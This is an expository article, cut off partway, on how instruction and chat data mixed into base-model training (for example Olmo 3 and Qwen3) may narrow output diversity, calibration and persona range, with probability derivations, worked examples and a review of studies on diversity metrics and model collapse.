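# Output diversity, calibration and persona range in base models pretrained on dialogue data

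## Base models and how dialogue data gets into them

A base model is a large language model before its developers train it to be an assistant. It continues the text it is given, so if it is given the opening of a news report, it writes more of the report. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as base models, and further training makes them answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Many researchers treat the base model as a broad imitator of human writing. They use it when they want varied samples, probabilities they can trust, or a simulation of many kinds of author, whereas an assistant would mostly answer in one manner.

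That view took shape when nearly all training text was written by people for other people. Developers now often add dialogue data, meaning instruction-and-answer pairs and chat transcripts written by people or models, to the training text of models they release as "base". This data may narrow what a base model produces, make its probabilities match real frequencies less closely, or shrink the range of authors it can imitate. These effects may also be too small to matter. No published study appears to have isolated them, and most of the evidence is indirect.

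### Next-token prediction and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. In training, a program runs real text through the model and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the tokens that actually came next get more probability. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T it is

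L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

that is, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token, averaged over the text.

A small example shows why this loss led people to expect varied and well-calibrated models. Suppose that after a certain phrase people write "tea" seven times in ten and "coffee" three times in ten. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms). A model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss on each "coffee" is very high, and a model that gives it 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. The minimum is at exactly 0.7. The same holds for every context in a corpus, so a model close to the minimum would give continuations about as varied as the ones people write, with probabilities that match how often those continuations occur. But training matches the distribution of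 the training text, which is the distribution of human text only to the extent that the corpus consists of human text.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Two common settings change these probabilities. Temperature, written τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes; at τ = 0.5 the 0.7 for "tea" rises to about 0.84, and at τ = 2 it falls to about 0.60. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so "coffee" would never appear with p at 0.7 or lower. Low temperature and a low p therefore make any model look less varied than it is, and a fair comparison of two models must use the same temperature and p for both.

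### The order of training

Developers train models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses trillions of tokens, nearly all of the training text. A main source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly crawls and archives billions of web pages (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Mid-training then continues the same next-token training for a shorter period on selected data, usually while developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised text such as code, mathematics and instructions with general text.

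Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers to instructions. Preference optimisation may follow, using a method such as DPO, which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) may come after that, rewarding the model's own answers when they pass some test. Most of this training uses text formatted with a chat template, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end, often with special tokens that occur nowhere else.

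A base checkpoint is the set of weights that developers release after pretraining and any mid-training, but before post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training that produced the Olmo 3 Base models from the Allen Institute for AI: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion tokens, and a stage to extend the length of text the models can handle. This last stage used 50 billion tokens for the model with 7 billion parameters and 100 billion for the one with 32 billion.

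### Deliberate mixing: Olmo 3 and Qwen3

Dialogue data gets into a base model in three ways. Developers deliberately mix it in, convert web documents into instructions and answers, or collect web pages that already contain chatbot text.

Mixing is the best documented of these. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, already had 17.0 billion tokens of instruction data in its mid-training pool. That data came from FLAN, a collection that uses templates to turn older benchmark tasks into instructions with answers. Olmo 3's developers published the full composition of its 100-billion-token mid-training mix, and the sums below are calculated from their figures.

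| Part of the mix | Tokens (billions) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 6.1 | FLAN 5.0; Tülu 3 SFT data 1.1 |
| Synthetic question-answering | 13.9 | Questions and answers made from Reddit threads, Wikipedia passages and web pages |
| Thinking traces | 8.3 | Step-by-step reasoning, mostly by other models |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 | Problems, solutions and rewritten web pages |
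| Code | 20.0 | Repository code and rewritten Python |
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.4 | Filtered documents |

The share of dialogue data in this mix depends on what counts as dialogue. The instruction rows make up about 6 per cent. Adding the synthetic questions and answers brings the share to 20 per cent, and adding the thinking traces brings it to 28 per cent. The mathematics data also includes about 0.9 billion tokens of conversational discussions of solutions. The Tülu 3 portion is the closest to an assistant's post-training data, since it comes from a dataset that the institute built for supervised fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues used an expanded version that includes examples filtered out of the final Tülu 3 set.

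The 6.1 billion tokens of instruction data equal about one thousandth of the nearly 6 trillion tokens used in pretraining. They come late in training, though, and some are probably repeated, because two thirds of the mix for the long-text stage is reused from the mid-training mix. If the reused portion kept the same proportions, it added another 2 billion tokens of instruction data for the smaller model and 4 billion for the larger. Because it comes late, the instruction data may matter more than its share suggests. The Olmo team concentrated its removal of leaked benchmark questions on these last stages, citing earlier work in which memorisation was strongest near the end of training.

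The team also tested ways to format the instruction data. When the training text kept a chat template's special tokens, the base model emitted them too. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer parse the answers. With the same template written as ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The developers removed the template and separated the turns with blank lines. A base checkpoint may therefore have trained on a billion tokens of assistant data, as Olmo 3's did, even if it never prints a chat marker.

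Much less is public about Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba's Qwen team, which released the weights but not the training data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a total of about 36 trillion training tokens. According to the report, the team used earlier Qwen2.5 models, including versions specialised in mathematics and code, to synthesise "trillions" of tokens in formats that include textbooks, question-answering, instructions and code snippets. The report also describes a second pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens, with a higher proportion of synthetic text and faster learning-rate decay.

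Qwen3's base checkpoints were therefore certainly trained on model-written instruction data. The amount has to be inferred, because the description of the data has no breakdown by format. "Trillions" of synthetic tokens means at least two trillion, which would be between 5 and 6 per cent of the corpus. If instructions made up only 1 per cent of those two trillion, that would still be 20 billion tokens, more than three times the instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. The true figure could be much higher or lower. It is also an inference that the second stage had a higher proportion of instructions than the first, and the description does not establish whether any of the text is multi-turn conversation. A large share of synthetic data does not necessarily include much dialogue. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), about 6.5 trillion of the more than 8 trillion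 synthetic tokens behind Arcee's Trinity models are rephrased web text.

### Turning web documents into instructions

Documents can be converted into dialogue without an existing stock of dialogues. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) replaced ordinary documents with instruction-and-answer pairs for the whole of pretraining. It started with about 21.5 million queries that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, or that came from existing instruction sets. A small language model turned each query into a template by replacing its specific parts with labelled gaps. A request to compare two named phones, for example, would become a request to compare two products. About 18 million templates remained after filtering.

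Next, a retrieval model found six templates for each web document that the document could both fill in and answer. A second small model filled the gaps and composed an answer, at least 80 per cent of which had to be copied from the document. A third model graded each instruction and answer pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline kept those graded 4 or higher. The pipeline produced about 1.08 billion instructions from a web corpus of about 300 billion tokens. These instructions used 4.3 million distinct templates, none of which accounted for more than 0.09 per cent of the total.

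The questions in the resulting dialogue data resemble real users' questions, and the answers are mostly the words of whoever wrote the web page. The data might therefore preserve more variety of voice than answers that a chatbot writes from scratch. But every document now appears as an answer to a request, and Patel and colleagues report that, as a result, a model trained this way consistently produces long answers and gives low probability to short ones. They chose not to measure perplexity, which rises and falls with cross-entropy loss on ordinary text, but they concede that standard pretraining would probably do better on it.

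Few developers go that far, but some already use milder forms of conversion. For one part of Olmo 3's synthetic question-answering data, for example, the developers had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI chat model, rewrite Reddit posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. This part alone supplied 5.9 billion tokens.

### Chatbot text already on the web

Users also publish chatbot transcripts on the web without any model developer's involvement. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users had made public through share links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The conversations contain 660,293 turns, averaging about 135 tokens from the user and 1,115 from the chatbot, for a total of roughly 0.8 billion tokens. This single collection by a university group is close in size to the Tülu 3 portion of Olmo 3's mix.

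This shows that such text is public in quantity, but not that any particular corpus contains it. Yan and colleagues needed an automated browser to load the pages, so an ordinary crawler may capture less. Evidence from the crawls themselves is rougher. Penedo and colleagues, in their work on Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 15-trillion-token web corpus released in 2024, counted phrases common in ChatGPT's output, such as "as a large language model" and "certainly!". The frequency was about constant up to the crawl labelled 2023-14, made a few months after ChatGPT's release, and rose steeply afterwards. Much chatbot text contains none of these phrases, however, and, as the researchers point out, people use some of them too.

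More recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI* (2026), which sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the 2026 samples, about one in ten pages on .com domains showed signs of AI editing or authorship, compared with 4.6 per cent on .org and about 1 per cent on .edu and .gov. The same test flagged 1.09 per cent of .com pages in January 2021, well before ChatGPT existed, so rates near 1 per cent may be mostly false alarms. Pew counted AI text of every kind, including product descriptions and articles, and chat transcripts are presumably a small part of it. A chatbot-written article still brings the chatbot's style into a corpus, but it does not give a model an example of a user asking and an assistant replying.

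Nobody selects this material as a data source, so composition tables like Olmo 3's don't list it separately. For the same reason, a developer who leaves out all instruction data but crawls the web in 2026 will still get some dialogue data.

### Why developers add it

Developers add dialogue data because it improves benchmark scores and because they expect post-training to go better when the model has already trained on instructions. Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect on scores by running mid-training twice on 100 billion tokens, once with instruction data and thinking traces and once without. Including this data raised the average across the team's benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, and every group of tasks improved.

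Scores rose on these benchmarks, but the gain is hard to attribute to dialogue data in particular because the team added or removed the two kinds of text together. The team's smaller experiments with reasoning data alone also raised mathematics scores, so the thinking traces may account for most of the largest gain. The comparison also used an early version of the mix, from which the developers had not yet removed leaked benchmark questions. They later found much of the leakage in FLAN, including complete validation or test sets.

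FineInstructions provides cleaner evidence that instructions themselves help. It compared 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on equal numbers of tokens from the same 300-billion-token corpus. Models trained on text converted into instructions and answers scored 33.0 per cent on MixEval, a blend of academic benchmarks, while those trained on the original documents scored 24.0 per cent. Some of that difference must come from familiarity with the format, since the test questions used the same "Instruction" and "Answer" labels as the converted text. But a rival conversion into questions and answers reached only 27.1 per cent, so format alone does not seem to explain the result.

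### Three properties and three kinds of comparison

None of these experiments measured the properties users usually want from a base model. Output diversity is how much independent samples for the same prompt differ, in wording or in meaning. Samples can differ in wording but tell the same story.

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur. For example, continuations to which it gives a probability of 0.3 occur about three times in ten.

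Persona range is the set of authors and speakers a model can imitate faithfully given a suitable context. It differs from the default persona, which is the speaker the model imitates when the context specifies almost nothing. A model's default could shift towards an assistant without its range narrowing.

Evidence on output diversity, calibration and persona range comes from comparisons of unequal strength. Most published results come from stage comparisons, which compare a base checkpoint with its own post-trained versions, such as Olmo 3 Base with Olmo 3 Instruct. These show the combined effect of fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, but they cannot show the effect of any dialogue data used before post-training, because both models share it. A family comparison compares base checkpoints from different developers, such as Olmo 3 and Qwen3. Their dialogue data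 differs, but so do their web text, code, size, number of training tokens and learning-rate schedule, any of which could produce an observed difference.

Researchers can attribute an effect to dialogue data only through a matched comparison, in which they train models that differ only in the presence or amount of that data. Such comparisons are feasible at modest scale. Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens of web text. For the last third of the run, they gave some models a mix with 5 per cent FLAN while a control group continued on web text alone. They then fine-tuned every model on one of four datasets and measured its loss on held-out web text. For the largest model, the loss was about 3, and the FLAN version and the control differed by less than 0.01 on all four datasets. This suggests that adding a small amount of instruction data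 does little harm to general prediction, at least in small models and with this older style of instruction. The experiment barely tests diversity or persona range, because the loss is an average over long stretches of ordinary web text, where the preceding words already fix the genre and the speaker. A model could keep the same average loss while its answers to a bare, open prompt converged on one voice.

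## What dialogue data should do to a model's probabilities

Probability theory predicts that dialogue data would make a model that fitted its corpus perfectly less varied on prompts that resemble the opening of a chat, and would hardly change it on other prompts. Real models fit their corpora imperfectly, and some of their imperfections could spread the effect to those other prompts.

### Two sources in one corpus

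Divide a training corpus into dialogue text and web text, where web text stands for everything else, and let λ be the share of documents that are dialogue. Write p_dialogue(c) for the probability that a dialogue document begins with the context c, and p_dialogue(x | c) for the probability that x comes next. Define p_web in the same way for web text. The share of all documents that begin with c and continue with x is then

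λ · p_dialogue(c) · p_dialogue(x | c) + (1 − λ) · p_web(c) · p_web(x | c).

Dividing by the share of documents that begin with c gives the probability of x after c in the whole corpus:

p(x | c) = w(c) · p_dialogue(x | c) + (1 − w(c)) · p_web(x | c),

where

w(c) = λ · p_dialogue(c) / [λ · p_dialogue(c) + (1 − λ) · p_web(c)].

The last line is Bayes' rule. λ is the prior probability that a document is dialogue, and w(c) is the posterior probability given its text so far, c. The rule is easier to use in odds form, where w/(1 − w) equals λ/(1 − λ) multiplied by the likelihood ratio p_dialogue(c)/p_web(c). This ratio is how many times more likely the context is in dialogue than in web text.

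So far the formula describes only the corpus, and it holds however one divides the text. It carries over to a model trained close to the minimum loss. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists enough data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and effective optimisation as the practical requirements for getting that close.

A model near the minimum must also use the context to narrow down which source it is continuing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, in this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the explanation to large practical models. *DEMix Layers* (2021) explicitly uses Bayes' rule at each step to estimate a text's domain, such as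 medicine or news, and weights the model's specialised components accordingly.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory on small networks, using artificial sequences for which the right probabilities could be calculated. In one experiment, each training sequence recorded the flips of one coin from a bag of coins with different biases. On flips of a fair coin, the trained network's loss rose at first and fell only later. With three coins that land heads 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time, for example, the ideal prediction after a single head is 58 per cent heads, even if the coin is fair, because that head is some evidence for the third coin. Dialogue text could disturb predictions about human text in the same way near the start of a document, before there is enough text to identify the source.

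### A worked example

Suppose a context calls for one of 16 answers, such as names for a character in a story. In web text, all 16 names are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 4 bits. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and 4 bits is the maximum for 16 answers. In dialogue text, one name has a probability of 80 per cent and the other 15 share the rest equally, which gives an entropy of 1.50 bits. Let λ be 5 per cent. The ideal model's behaviour then depends on how typical the context is of dialogue.

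| Context | w(c) | Probability of the favourite | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times likelier in web text | 0.03% | 6.3% | 4.00 | 6.3% |
| Equally likely in both | 5% | 9.9% | 3.99 | 6.4% |
| 19 times likelier in dialogue | 50% | 43% | 3.21 | 21% |
| 200 times likelier in dialogue | 91% | 74% | 1.86 | 55% |

In a neutral context, the dialogue data would have a barely noticeable effect on samples. In the most chat-like context, more than half of all pairs of samples match, and top-p sampling with p at 0.7 would always return the most likely output.

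A short prompt can reach a likelihood ratio of 200, because ratios multiply from one token to the next. If each token of a prompt is twice as likely in dialogue as in web text, given the tokens before it, w passes one half after five tokens when λ is 5 per cent and after ten when λ is 0.1 per cent. Cutting the share of dialogue fifty-fold therefore adds only five tokens, so even a small share can dominate the answer to a prompt with strong assistant cues.

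The narrowing in this example comes entirely from dialogue text favouring one name. If dialogue text also spread its answers evenly over the 16 names, the entropy would stay at 4 bits for every value of w. Mixing tends to preserve variety, since the entropy of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of its sources' entropies. At w = 50 per cent, that average is 2.75 bits and the mixture's entropy is 3.21 bits.

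### One more speaker

The same formula supports the case against worrying. Dialogue data adds a term to the mixture but keeps the web term, so p(x | c) is at least (1 − w(c)) · p_web(x | c), and no continuation that people write on the web can lose more than the fraction w(c) of its probability. When the context clearly belongs to a court judgment or a nineteenth-century letter, w(c) is close to zero and the loss is negligible. On this view, dialogue data may shift the default persona, because chats often begin with a bare question, but it adds one kind of speaker to the model's range without removing any.

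*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) offers some support. The researchers measured how likely the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model was to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with a denial of inner experience. The probability stayed near zero across four trillion tokens of pretraining, although the corpus contains the phrase. The researchers had expected the model to learn chatbots' stock disclaimers from recent web text. The base model could still play a chatbot that denies having experiences when a story called for one. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens then multiplied the probability of a denial after the prompt by about 200.

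This result compares training stages of a small model using one phrase. The instruction data in OLMo 2's mid-training was FLAN, which consists of converted benchmark tasks and presumably contains few examples of chatbots talking about themselves, so the result is weak evidence about mid-training on modern assistant transcripts. It does show that a base model can learn to imitate a chatbot without behaving like one by default.

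The argument also assumes that the training data still includes web text. With a fixed budget of tokens, 5 per cent dialogue means 5 per cent less web text, which is a minor loss. But when Patel and colleagues converted every document into an instruction and an answer, λ was 1, so the mixture had no web term and the assumption failed.

Even where the web term remains, it can become too small to matter in practice. At a likelihood ratio of 10,000, w is 99.8 per cent and a web continuation may keep only 0.2 per cent of its former probability, so a hundred samples would probably not include it.

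### Where real models depart from the ideal

A finite network cannot store a separate w for every context. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, illustrate the kind of error this causes by fitting a single bell curve to data from two bell curves. The fit is wrong however much data there is, and its peak may fall between the two, where neither source has much probability. The equivalent in language would be a voice between a chatbot's and a human author's, in contexts where the ideal model would produce one or the other. This error should be smaller in larger models.

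Training order also matters. The derivation assumes a thoroughly shuffled corpus, whereas developers tend to put dialogue data late in training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured trained models' loss on their training batches, in the original order. Models whose learning rate had stayed constant, or had fallen only to a tenth of its peak, strongly overfitted the last data. Those whose rate had fallen to zero did not, and their loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, studied this pattern in models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and found that the data a model would retain best could be predicted from how the optimiser averages its past updates.

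The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also suggests that data seen late in training can have extra influence, but that how much depends on the learning-rate schedule. In its test of a small language model, a higher proportion of curated data in the last tenth of training helped most when the learning rate fell rapidly at the same time. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, the same data made the score slightly worse.

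In Olmo 3, instruction data makes up about 0.1 per cent of the whole corpus and 6 per cent of the mid-training mix. If the model weighted all its data equally, λ would be 0.1 per cent, and a context 200 times more likely in dialogue than in other text would have a w of 17 per cent. If only the mid-training mix counted, w would be 93 per cent for the same context. Both figures treat shares of tokens as shares of documents. The true value is probably somewhere between them, so the effect could be anything from mild to strong.

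If late training also made the model forget some of its earlier training, the web term itself would shrink. Liu and colleagues measured this kind of forgetting with code, in matched models with 160 million parameters. After fine-tuning on Python, the loss on held-out web text was 5.254 for the model pretrained only on web text, 5.369 for one that had switched entirely to code late in pretraining, and 5.079 for one that had received 20 per cent code mixed with web text. Keeping general text in the mix therefore seems to prevent most of the forgetting. Mid-training mixes do include some general text, although web pages and PDFs make up only a third of Olmo 3's.

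Patterns typical of chat might also become more likely in text unrelated to chat. The same weights process every kind of text, so an adjustment that makes a numbered list more likely after a user's question may also make one more likely after an interviewer's question. The model would then act as if w in the formula were higher than it is.

Even an ideal model would show some spillover, because contexts don't always reveal which source they came from, and formatting affects how often they do. Any context that contains a chat template's special tokens has w = 1, so these tokens help distinguish chat from other text. Olmo 3's developers replaced the template with blank lines, which made their dialogues look more like the exam papers, FAQs and forum threads on the web. Contexts like these now get an intermediate w.

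Chatbot-written articles are even harder to separate because they appear among human articles on the same subjects. They count as web text in the formula, so they change p_web itself, and a low λ does not limit their effect.

How narrow p_dialogue is depends on who wrote the dialogue. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The tuned models gave very high probability to their own output and much lower probability to what people had written. This comparison suggests that transcripts from one such model would be a narrow source, much like the favourite name in the example. Answers by many web authors would be a broader source, as would transcripts from several dissimilar models, though models from different developers may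 also give similar answers.

### Rare content and synthetic data

Rare words, facts and styles may also drop out of training data that comes from narrow sources. If a model gives a phrase a probability of one in a thousand, a set of a thousand samples will lack the phrase about 37 per cent of the time, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. When the phrase is missing, a second model trained only on those samples has no examples of it to learn from. If the second model's samples are then used to train a third, more of the rare items disappear, and those already lost cannot return.

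Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting decline model collapse and demonstrated it with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block of the training set, and fine-tuned the next model on the generated text. Over several rounds, the models produced more and more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some errors it would never have made. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

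The set-up favoured collapse. In the main condition, the researchers discarded all human text in each round. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and so removes rare wording before any retraining. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. Accumulating data is closer to what developers do, but *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

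Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, among them a rise in average loss, a loss of variance and the disappearance of rare data. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions such as deleting all earlier data, but they take the threat to rare data seriously. A model's average loss can hold steady while its loss on rare text gets worse. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) applies the concern to languages and dialects with little text online, which would be among the first content to disappear because they are already rare.

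*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence most relevant to base models. The researchers trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters to compare ordinary web text with text written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model, mixing the two in varying proportions. The chat model rephrased web pages, either as clean prose or as conversational questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from keywords.

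Given enough data, a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss on held-out human text 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. A mix with two thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone, and a mix with one third textbooks helped only after about 20 billion tokens. This is plausibly because a rephrased page keeps the rare names and facts of its source, while a chapter written from keywords contains only what the chat model produces unaided. If so, answers based on documents should do less harm than answers a chatbot writes from scratch.

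This matched comparison is evidence against the idea that any model-written text degrades a base model. But it covered a single round of synthetic data, measured average loss, and did not test multi-turn dialogues. The web text was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit may have come from cleaning it up. The researchers found that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower distribution of words than the web text, but they did not measure how varied the trained models' samples were.

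### Calibrated to which distribution?

A loss averaged over human text does not show whether the model's probabilities match human frequencies in a particular context. The ideal model gives the favourite name a probability of 74 per cent in the example's most chat-like context. This is perfectly calibrated to the training mix, because 74 per cent of all the documents in the corpus that begin this way continue with that name. However, the name follows in only about 6 per cent of the web documents with the same beginning. If people wrote the web text, the model overstates how often a person would choose the name by a factor of nearly 12.

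The right standard depends on the use. A base model needs to be calibrated to human text if it is to stand in for human respondents. Kang, Wright and colleagues argue for this use. They describe human dialogue as a mixture over speakers' hidden states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals, and assume that the training corpus is representative of human writing. Model-written dialogue violates this assumption most severely where prompts resemble chat, even if people wrote 95 per cent of the corpus.

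Their measurements suggest that the damage may be limited. A model that matched human dialogue would, on average, assign people's replies about the same probability as its own samples. The base models, including Qwen3 models trained on model-written instructions, came close to this. The test is weak evidence of calibration, though, because a model that gave every token the same probability would pass it perfectly. It also used the human user's next message in a conversation already under way, whereas dialogue data would be more likely to distort the assistant's reply.

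Average loss on web text is even worse at detecting narrowing. An ideal model gives every web document at least 1 − λ times the probability that a model of web text alone would give it. With λ at 5 per cent, the loss summed over a whole document can therefore rise by at most 0.05 (in natural logarithms), or 0.00005 per token for a document of a thousand tokens. The tiny difference that Liu and colleagues found with FLAN is thus compatible with severe narrowing on chat-like prompts. Contexts that are 200 times more likely in dialogue than in web text can make up at most one in 200 of the contexts at any given position in web text, so they barely affect the average, but a researcher who asks a base model questions may be using such a context every time.

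## How varied a base model's samples are

Average loss barely changes when a model's output narrows, so researchers have to measure variety by drawing samples and comparing them with each other. Most compare a base model with its post-trained versions, and they usually find that the base model's samples are far more varied. A few recent experiments test for narrowing in base models themselves by sampling with prompts that resemble a chat to different degrees.

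### Measuring variety

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, distinguish per-input diversity, the variety among several outputs for one prompt, from across-input diversity, the variety in a set that contains one output for each of many prompts. Generating a hundred different stories from one prompt requires per-input diversity. A model that gives each prompt one fixed answer has none, yet it can score well on across-input diversity because the prompts differ.

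Samples can vary in wording (lexical diversity) or in meaning (semantic diversity). Lexical metrics count recurring words and short word sequences. For example, Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in reference translations. Self-BLEU scores each output against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity.

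Semantic metrics rely on an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For K outputs with vectors e₁, …, e_K of length one, the mean pairwise distance is

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of outputs. D is 0 when all outputs have the same vector and close to 1 when they are unrelated.

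The Vendi score uses the same similarities but expresses variety as a count. Dividing the K × K matrix of cosines by K gives a matrix whose eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_K sum to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ). Sixteen identical outputs score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16, so people often read the score as the effective number of distinct outputs.

The Vendi score and mean pairwise distance can give different results. Suppose one set of 16 stories contains eight copies each of two unrelated stories, and another contains 13 copies of one story plus three others, all unrelated. The Vendi scores are nearly equal, at 2.00 and 1.99, but the mean pairwise distances are 0.53 and 0.35. Two stories picked at random are more likely to differ in the first set, but the second contains twice as many distinct stories. Which set is more varied depends on whether the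 user wants typical samples to differ or wants rare ones to appear at all.

Lexical and semantic metrics can disagree even more. "The king died at dawn", "Our monarch passed away before sunrise" and "Death took His Majesty early that morning" describe the same event but share no words, so their Self-BLEU is zero. "The king died at dawn", "The king wed at dawn" and "The king fled at dawn" describe three different events but share four of their five words. The metrics also disagree on real samples. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from several post-trained models. Prompts whose answers had high embedding similarity tended to have high Self-BLEU too, but the median rank correlation was only between 0.19 and 0.40, depending on the model.

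### What post-training removes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed comparison of training stages for a current open model. They took 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and generated 16 outputs per prompt from each, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The 15 tasks included summarisation, code, mathematics, story writing and questions on contested topics, and most had about 500 prompts.

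The 12 post-trained checkpoints were trained from one base checkpoint in three ways. For the Think models, SFT used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. The Think and Instruct models both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base checkpoint.

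The table gives the change in mean pairwise distance at each stage, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the base checkpoint's distance.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The average distance was 0.32 for the base checkpoint, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Some of the largest losses were on PRISM, a set of value-laden and contested questions, where both final models kept only 22 per cent of the base checkpoint's distance. The low temperature does not explain these differences. At the settings its developers recommend, a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.7, the base checkpoint's distance rose only to 0.37.

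Even the base checkpoint's 16 samples amounted to between three and four distinct outputs on average, ranging from 2.0 on algebra problems to 6.9 on stories. It is hard to tell whether that is narrow, because Karouzos and colleagues had no comparable figure for 16 people answering the same prompts.

The differences between stages hint that dialogue data in mid-training may reduce variety. SFT trains the model to predict the next token of instructions and answers, as mid-training does with such text, and it removed far more variety than reinforcement learning applied directly to the base checkpoint (RL-Zero). But SFT uses almost only dialogue, whereas mid-training mixes it with web pages and code. The RL-Zero models also changed less overall. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K's problems on a single attempt, close to the base checkpoint's 56 per cent, while the final Think model solved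 93 per cent.

The 38 per cent figure for Instruct also needs care, because this model started from the narrowed Think checkpoint. Its SFT stage recovered a median of 40 per cent of the variety that had been lost. More dialogue data therefore made the model more varied, plausibly because the new answers came from more sources. But retraining a narrowed model on almost any new data might have had some of the same effect, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of broader sources.

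*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how the amount of dialogue data affects diversity. Models fine-tuned on more examples wrote less varied stories, and diversity also fell as a model fitted the fine-tuning data more closely. This is a matched comparison of the amount of data, but it covers fine-tuning and not mid-training. The results fit the expectation that narrow training answers make a model's output narrower, and that the effect is stronger in larger models because they fit those answers better.

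Springer and colleagues also compared released base checkpoints with their instruction-tuned versions, using Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion. Each model generated stories that began "Once upon a time". A chat model then gave a one-word label to each story's main character, location, genre and five other attributes, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels. The stories became more varied with model size for base models and less varied for instruction-tuned ones.

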